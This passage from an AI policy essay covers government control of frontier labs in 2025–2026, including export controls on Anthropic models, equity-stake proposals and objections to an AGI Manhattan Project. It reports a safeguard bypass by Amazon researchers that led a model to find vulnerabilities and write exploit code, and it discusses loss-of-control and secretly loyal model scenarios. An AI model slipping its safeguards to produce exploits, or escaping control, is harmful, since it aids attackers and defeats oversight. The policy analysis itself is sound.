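The executive order creating the Genesis Mission provided no new money. In December 2025 the Department of Energy announced the program's first investments, worth a little over $320 million. A program on the scale of the Manhattan Project would cost about 400 times as much every year, and the four largest cloud companies together spend $320 million about every four hours. Genesis may have received more since, but it would have to grow enormously to be comparable to the Manhattan Project.

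OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others agreed to work with the department and remained private companies. The department has to vet users and protect classified data, which could delay access for some university scientists, but the platform is meant to let more researchers use AI. Jeffrey Ding would probably prefer it to a race to AGI. The program's name is a poor guide for both supporters and critics, since the program has little in common with what the Commission proposed a year earlier.

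### The Pentagon's two threats

The government came closer to commanding an AI company in February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to drop its limits on using Claude for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. He threatened to compel the company under the Defense Production Act or label it a supply chain risk if it refused. These threats contradict each other, because compelling Anthropic implies that Claude is essential to the armed forces, while the label implies that it is too dangerous for their suppliers to use.

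The act might not have worked. A company may turn down a priority-rated order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something it doesn't supply. Anthropic could have argued that its limits were regular terms, and that a Claude without them was a different product, one it didn't supply. The Pentagon could have replied that it wanted the same model and was only asking the company to stop restricting how its customer used it. No court had to decide, because Hegseth used the label instead.

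He formally applied the label in March. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) explains that the label is generally for firms tied to foreign adversaries, and that this was reportedly its first public use against a US company. Anthropic sued in two courts. A federal judge in California paused the designation, but an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend it during the narrower case there. Noble and McSherry (2026), in *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, call the administration's approach to AI safety haphazard at best. Their organization, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, told a court that the Pentagon's actions against Anthropic were unconstitutional.

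Trump had also told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Staff who relied on Claude lost a tool for reasons unrelated to how well it worked, which partly supports the fear of slower diffusion. The damage was limited because agencies could use other suppliers, and OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the deadline. If the government had merged the labs into one project, it would have had no second supplier, though it might not have needed one because its own employees would have written the terms of use.

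Outsiders couldn't judge the dispute very well because Claude was already running on classified networks. The public couldn't see what the armed forces had done with it or which uses Anthropic's limits had blocked.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to both. According to a Center for Strategic and International Studies analysis cited by News Anyway, any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, needed an approved export license to use either model. This extends an old principle of export law, under which showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country.

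The order targeted foreigners, but Anthropic cut off everyone, including Americans, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) adds that the restriction covered the company's own foreign employees. Foreign researchers at an American lab therefore could not use the lab's best released model. Critics expect this problem from a secret national project, but here the government created it overnight and without security clearances.

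Amazon researchers had set off the suspension by finding a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. If so, the order kept Fable 5 from ordinary customers while attackers still had tools that were just as good at finding these vulnerabilities. But Anthropic had an interest in reaching that result, and the government published no test of its own.

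To get the models back, Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Someone could still get through by trying repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of success, a person who made 100 attempts would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The real chance is probably lower, because attempts aren't independent and a company can ban a user who keeps trying. Anthropic reported that government testers found the safeguards "extraordinarily strong".

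Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 began to return to users worldwide the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). No statute requires a company to get approval before releasing an AI model in the United States, but Anthropic effectively needed it for those 18 days. Mythos 5 returned more slowly. Selected American organizations could use it from 26 June, but in July Anthropic was still negotiating access for its partners abroad.

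The government gave little account of its reasoning. Lutnick's letter to the company cited "diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risk that they would reach the wrong users. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) says Commerce never explained the controls. Future decisions may be even harder to check. According to a summary in a policy database, an executive order from the same month, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President), provides for classified benchmarking of AI models. Customers who lose a model because of a classified test can't find out whether the test was sound.

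Chinese open-source developers can't have caught up much during the 18-day suspension, though NDTV Profit reports criticism that it gave them time to do so. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, it falls by only about 5 percent in 18 days. The loss of trust is more serious. A foreign firm that had built a product on Fable 5 had no warning on 12 June and no promise that the model wouldn't be suspended again. A foreign government that switches to a Chinese or domestic model for this reason may not switch back.

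The suspension also changed how a competitor launched its product. In late June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to "a small group of trusted partners" at the government's request, and warned that this kind of oversight "should not become the long-term default". The request had no legal force, but OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company that released a model the government worried about, which probably made it more willing to comply.

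If officials can stop a release within hours under existing law, they don't need to own a lab to keep a dangerous model away from the public. But stopping a release doesn't protect a model from spies or give the state a better one, which were Leopold Aschenbrenner's main reasons for a state project.

### Half the stock, or a twentieth

Talk of government ownership also peaked that June. Senator Sanders's bill, S. 4825, would enact his plan for a half stake in AI companies. The companies would transfer the shares once, and a seven-member commission would oversee the fund, which would make direct payments to the public as it grew. The Congressional Research Service notes that the government would also get voting rights and board seats, and that companies or their shareholders might challenge the law as unconstitutional.

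If the bill passed, an employee's shares would lose about half their value, other things being equal, so Anthropic's average yearly award of about $2 million would be worth about $1 million. The votes matter more to the argument about diffusion, because a government with half the votes could block a release or insist on a product it wanted.

President Trump made a vaguer proposal on 5 June, telling reporters that the government might take stakes in companies like OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and that "you make them a partnership in this revolution". *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) connects this to pressure from Trump's supporters, including Steve Bannon, whose program had been attacking AI companies over copyright and jobs. OpenAI reportedly offered the government a 5 percent stake. That would give the government a small share of the profit and too few votes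 to win alone, so the offer is much less like Sanders's bill than the word "stake" suggests. By July the White House had released no details.

The government already has holdings of this kind elsewhere. The Congressional Research Service lists $8.9 billion of Intel stock, planned or completed investments of $2 billion in nine quantum computing companies, and $874 million in seven semiconductor companies. The government's control over a company does not always match its stake. In the Intel deal, officials took no board seat and agreed to vote with the company's directors on most matters. At U.S. Steel, the government has no ordinary stake but holds a special "golden share" that lets it veto some major decisions.

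Nvidia and AMD reportedly agreed to share revenue with the government in return for permission to export chips. This may be the most troubling example, because the government now earns more if it decides that an export is safe. A government that held shares in OpenAI would have a similar conflict of interest when deciding whether to suspend one of Anthropic's models.

Adam Thierer opposes every form of nationalization. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he calls outright ownership "hard" nationalization, and equity stakes or profit-sharing partnerships "soft" nationalization. He thinks both rest on the premise that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets. In his view, markets are a way to discover what nobody knows beforehand. Many firms try different products and business models, customers reject most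 of them, and the survivors show what works. A government that co-owned AI systems would have to decide which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop, so ideas officials overlooked might never be tried.

Thierer links to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay on extraordinary intervention as a source of more sensible policies, and like them he accepts taxes and general regulation. But he writes for a free-market think tank, and his argument doesn't depend on AI spreading slowly. He applies it to information technology in general, and would presumably apply it to an AI that transformed the economy in two years. His argument therefore covers more cases than the normal-technology view, but it offers less to someone who thinks the danger from AI is unlike any earlier one, because markets discover which products are harmful partly by letting people sell them.

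Thierer goes too far when he treats all state involvement as government control. A 5 percent holding with no board seat wouldn't require officials to choose a technical approach. But Lutnick decided whether the public could have Fable 5 even though the government held no shares in the company, and that is the kind of decision Thierer fears. His argument works best against official discretion over products, and state shareholding is a poor guide to how much of that discretion officials have.

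The Congressional Research Service is more neutral. It notes that concentrated investment in AI, by governments or anyone else, could draw capital away from other industries in the near term, and that the public would share the losses from a crash. It also cites a study of Chinese AI firms with both state and private venture capital. The state had invested first in 71 percent of them, possibly as a signal to private investors, and its investments often gave it a say in the company. So state shareholding can attract private money instead of driving it out, at least where investors want to align with the government. This benefit matters less to American labs, which have had no trouble finding investors.

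### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

By the autumn the White House had turned to voluntary controls. On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

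The accord has four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models during training and use, including for unintended hacking. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor checks it again. A committee of independent directors on the company's board receives the reports and makes sure somebody fixes the problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government appoints no auditor and that there is no common testing method, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and tests.

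The accord probably won't slow diffusion much, since nobody outside a company can use it to delay a release. For the same reason, it offers little protection if a company decides to release something unsafe.

Trump signed an order the same day telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. Under the order, "Super Intelligence" could cover a program that sorts mail, so any later law that depends on a threshold for superintelligence will need a clearer term.

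Five days later Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. The force will consult consumers, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton must also develop "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats", according to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*. On 5 November the Justice Department added its own task force to work with him. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that this task force will try to protect American AI from foreign states, criminal groups and fraudsters.

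Neither body owns anything, and neither needs the power to license models in order to consult or prosecute. But Clayton also runs the intelligence agencies, which publish very little. If the Force starts advising on which models are safe to release, companies and customers may learn the decision but not the reasons, as they did in June.

### Amodei asks for a power to block

The most detailed proposal for state control now comes from Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic, the company that has been subject to most of it. In June 2026 he complained that policy moves far more slowly than AI. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wanted mandatory tests for cyber and biological risks, loss of control and automated research. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) went further and set out five principles for a law. He rejects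 a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead.

Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the details in Spanish. The law would apply only to frontier developers.

1. They would assess risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using one internally, as well as at release.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine each model, and regulators could block its training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
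3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, somewhat like bank supervisors.
4. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor, except for safety work.
5. Regulators could stop a company from training or deploying models above certain levels of capability until its safety had improved to match.

Under the fourth principle's waiting period, a hospital could use the new model from the first day, because only the developer's own research would have to wait. This fits the normal-technology view unusually well, since it slows invention without slowing adoption. The powers to block a release, by contrast, could slow adoption a great deal. The fifth principle needs a threshold, which raises the problem of measuring AGI again. Amodei gives no numbers and would leave them to a qualified agency such as CAISI,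 which would also have to decide when a model counted as "much" more capable than the last one.

Anthropic has applied part of this plan to itself by delaying the first stage of its next model's training for at least six weeks. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports most of the plan but doubts that the tests and audits would have any force. He also finds that the labs, wanting to protect their intellectual property, haven't given outside evaluators the full access they promised.

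David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, had already attacked a similar idea in August, when Amodei and others wanted a regulator to test models before release. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him calling it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans line up for driving licenses. He expects a testing queue to delay models while China gets ahead, and he accuses Anthropic of exaggerating the dangers so that regulation will shut out smaller competitors. Amodei's exemption for smaller companies addresses part of this, but it wouldn't help a startup about to reach the frontier, which would then face the full cost of complying with the rules.

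Whether a queue forms depends mostly on staff. Commerce took 18 days to clear Fable 5, with a cabinet secretary involved. If six companies each submitted four models a year and every review took 18 days, one team could finish about 20 of the 24, and by the end of the year a new submission would wait more than two months for review to begin. Two teams could handle all 24 with time to spare. A second team would cost very little compared with the delay, but CAISI already has trouble hiring enough people for one.

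## Objections from people who expect superintelligence

Dario Amodei wants regulators to be able to block a model because he expects AI to become much more dangerous soon. Several researchers who also expect this still oppose a Manhattan Project for AGI. They accept much of Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast, including the possibility of a decisive strategic advantage, but think it is a reason not to race.

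### A project that invites sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) criticizes the congressional commission's proposal by name. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. Schmidt also chairs the Special Competitive Studies Project, which had called for programs modeled on the Manhattan Project a few months earlier.

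Hendrycks and his co-authors expect China to try to stop an American project to build superintelligence before it succeeds or goes wrong. They imagine a desert compound full of AI chips and top researchers, with superintelligence as its stated goal, which China could see by satellite. If the project succeeded, China would be at America's mercy, and if the Americans lost control of the AI, everyone might die.

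They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each power holds back because it expects its rivals to sabotage any bid for dominance. A rival might begin by spying on researchers' phones, then corrupt the training data, then openly attack the data center's power or cooling. Missiles would be close to a last resort. Covert sabotage is easier because developers can't predict exactly how a training run will turn out, so they may not suspect an attack when a model disappoints. Burying data centers would make construction take three to five times as long and wouldn't keep out hackers or disloyal staff.

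An advocate of a state project can reply that private data centers are just as exposed to attack and that the state would at least guard them. Guards help against saboteurs but don't stop missiles, and an announced bid for dominance gives a rival a stronger motive to attack than a company selling chatbots does. But Hendrycks and colleagues also write that large corporations are already financing several "AI Manhattan Projects" aimed at superintelligence. By their logic, China should fear those too, so they are partly objecting to anyone pursuing superintelligence, not just a state.

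History only partly supports their prediction. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, but neither country could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s, before China had a bomb, but didn't. Attacking a nuclear power's AI project would be riskier still, though a government might try a cyberattack that nobody could trace.

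Deterrence also requires rivals to recognize a dangerous project in time. METR couldn't robustly measure GPT-5.6 Sol even with OpenAI's help, and a foreign intelligence service would usually know less. A rival might therefore attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest inspections, perhaps by AI systems that could check a site without revealing its secrets, but they admit this is speculative.

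They also disagree with Aschenbrenner about security. They would protect models against terrorists, but think keeping out a superpower could take years and do more harm than good. They write that strict vetting would drive out Chinese nationals, who make up more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies, and that moving everyone else to an isolated site would make sabotage more likely.

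### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument the advocates' assumptions that superintelligence would give its first builder a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and know this. They claim only that the case for a race needs both assumptions, not that either is true.

A decisive advantage would have to defeat nuclear retaliation, so a nuclear-armed rival would have good reason to attack before the project finished. The rival might hold off if it could steal the results, but then the United States would have no lead. It might also hold off if it expected to win, but then the race would be close and the Americans would have no time to spare for safety. This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner, whose safety argument depends on a clear lead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes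 the related argument that a race would raise the chance of a crisis over Taiwan turning into war.

Even if nobody attacked the project, it could lose control of the AI it built. A decisive lead probably requires very fast progress, because rivals would catch up if progress were gradual, and very fast progress leaves engineers the least time to develop controls. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear that leaders afraid of losing the race might accept a 10 percent or greater risk of losing control. Ten percent is more than 30,000 times the limit that the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly set before the first atomic test, which was a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere.

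If the project kept control of a superintelligence, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their own country as over China. Katzke and Futerman think an American victory could end the liberal democracy it was supposed to defend.

I find this the strongest argument against a race, because an advocate who drops its premises also loses the reason to race. But it doesn't cover advantages that are worth having yet too small for a rival to risk war over, as better tools for cyberattacks might be. Katzke and Futerman don't object to the United States keeping a general lead in technology, so their argument mostly doesn't apply to a state program with that sort of aim.

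### How much trust restraint requires

Advocates often reply that a race is unavoidable because countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing no matter what the other does. Katzke and Futerman think countries face a trust dilemma instead, in which each prefers to hold back as long as it believes the other will too.

In their illustration, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Suppose a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is then worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. With payoffs like these, countries could cooperate even if they had fairly poor ways of checking on each other.

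However, the result depends heavily on the payoffs. Katzke and Futerman assume that a state regards being at a rival's mercy as the worst possible outcome, but scoring that outcome 0 instead of 1 hardly reflects this.

| Value of racing alone | Value of holding back alone | Confidence needed that the rival will hold back |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 11% |
| 9 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | −20 | 72% |
| 12 | 0 | No level is enough |

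The last row is a prisoner's dilemma. Leaders who thought they could win safely would believe that row described their situation, and leaders who mostly feared being left behind would need good evidence that rivals were holding back before they stopped. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

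Katzke and Futerman expect that evidence to be available because a superintelligence project would need the very largest data centers, which satellites can see. This argument looks weaker in 2026 than it did in 2024. Companies now own enormous data centers that can either train models or serve customers, and Anthropic sped up its AI research inside an ordinary business. An inspector would have to know what the chips were doing, which is much harder than locating the data centers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reject a voluntary moratorium partly because nobody could verify it, and partly because armies want some of the dangerous abilities it would forbid.

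### One Western project or several

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson assume that somebody in the West will build AGI and ask the narrower question of whether a single project should do it. Forethought is a research organization that studies the transition to very advanced AI, and Davidson has estimated how long it would take AI to automate all cognitive work.

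Merging the labs would end the race between them, but regulation could slow that race too, and companies sometimes compete to look safer. The effect on China is harder to predict. Pooling chips might give the United States a longer lead and more time to be careful, but it might also prompt China to pool its own chips or blockade Taiwan. A government that had justified the project as a way to win a race might also find it politically hard to pause.

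A single project wouldn't clearly be more secure either. It would have fewer systems to defend and more help from the state, but it would attract more determined attacks, and sooner. Hadshar and Davidson think centralizing is more likely to stop weaker groups, such as terrorists, from stealing models than to stop China, which has the resources to keep trying. Aschenbrenner worries most about theft by China.

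For them, the deciding objection is that a single project would concentrate power. With several labs, experts at one have the skill and incentive to expose a rival that secretly builds a model loyal to its boss. Competing labs also have to sell their best systems to keep up, so more people can use them. A single project could license its model to many companies, but it could withdraw the licenses once it was powerful enough to ignore its own rules. Forethought concludes that centralizing is "probably net bad" but stresses that this is very uncertain.

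### Conditions for a central project

Some researchers have set out what would make a centralized project tolerable. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) takes no position on whether to have one. It proposes that Congress create a board of technical experts with the power to refuse new training runs. Either staff or leaders could trigger an emergency pause, and the project would have to present evidence of safety before each new stage. Urgent warnings would go directly to top decision-makers, as they do in a US intelligence system that, in its first year, cut the time critical messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

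Hastings-Woodhouse also points out that the government might get a single project without nationalizing any companies. If the president used the Defense Production Act to direct enough computing power to a government project, no company could train a frontier model outside it. She notes that lawyers dispute whether this would work, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. If it did, a power that now seems a fairly mild form of state involvement could create a government monopoly.

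The philosopher William MacAskill tentatively supports a project shared by several democracies. In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he models it on Intelsat, an organization countries formed to run communications satellites. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, enough to make ordinary decisions alone, but major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founding members. Each founder could shut down the data centers. Members would need permission to train any model with more than 10²⁷ operations, about two and a half times what Grok 3 took. Countries outside the project would get a share of the profits if they behaved well, which would give them less reason to sabotage it.

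According to a footnote, MacAskill has grown more hesitant about a central project since he first wrote the proposal, partly because he now thinks an explosion in AI capabilities may be fairly muted. This moves his forecast a little closer to the normal-technology view.

### The case for a halt

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue that no project should build superintelligence until researchers know how to control it, which could take decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that thinks building superintelligence soon would probably cause human extinction. They want governments to prepare an "off switch", meaning the laws, inspections and chip controls that would let them stop frontier AI development everywhere.

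Barnett and Scher rate a US national project as a high risk for war, loss of control and lasting authoritarian rule. They also object to private development with light regulation, which they call extremely unsafe. They rate its risk as lower than a national project's for war and authoritarian rule, equally high for loss of control, and higher for misuse, since companies would probably release dangerous models. These ratings are their own judgments.

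In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes limiting the computing power that anyone may use to train or run a model, and making developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine high autonomy, broad ability and superior intelligence. He wants "Tool AI" instead, which can be very capable as long as people can control it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to remain a tool without drastic policy, whereas Aguirre thinks governments have to force that outcome.

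### Where the two camps agree and part

Katzke and Futerman themselves connect their argument to the normal-technology view. Citing Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, they write that if AI spreads gradually, as industrial technologies did, other countries can keep up and nobody gains a decisive advantage. A crash program would then gain little. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* lists both extremes among the possible results of AGI. Bottlenecks could slow progress and competitors could soon catch up, or the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government.

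Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang agree with Narayanan and Kapoor on several points. They say AGI has "no clear finish line". They stress the importance of adoption, pointing out that Britain introduced the tank but Germany later made better use of it. They prefer mandatory testing and legal liability to nationalization, and doubt that licensing would work because most agencies lack the expertise.

The two camps disagree about who should have powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor would spread it widely and rely on resilience. Hendrycks and his co-authors would track advanced chips as governments track enriched uranium, and would ban the release of any open-weight model with an expert virologist's skills. They also value resilience, but want restrictions to allow time to build it. The two camps could therefore oppose the same spending bill but disagree about what law to pass instead. For example, Narayanan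 and Kapoor's camp would welcome an American open-weight model even after it became capable enough to worry the other camp.

If the normal-technology view is wrong and superintelligence is only a few years away, the objections to a state project fare very differently.

| Objection | If superintelligence is near |
|---|---|
| AGI is not a deliverable | Still applies to AGI, less to an automated AI researcher |
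| No threshold gives a lasting lead | Fails if research speeds up sharply and rivals can't copy it |
| Private developers can outspend the state | Weaker, since Congress might spend as it did in the pandemic |
| The state can't hire the people it needs | Still applies until AI replaces most researchers |
| A crash program draws effort away from adoption | Mostly fails, since a decisive lead would matter more |
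| State control and secrecy slow the spread of AI | The delay remains, but some people would welcome it |
| A race is itself the danger | Much stronger |

The objection about adoption still partly holds. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang note that even if a superintelligent AI designed a defense against nuclear missiles, how fast a country could build it might depend on the factories it already had. A government that had diverted power and equipment from those factories to train the AI could reach superintelligence first and still wait years for the defense.
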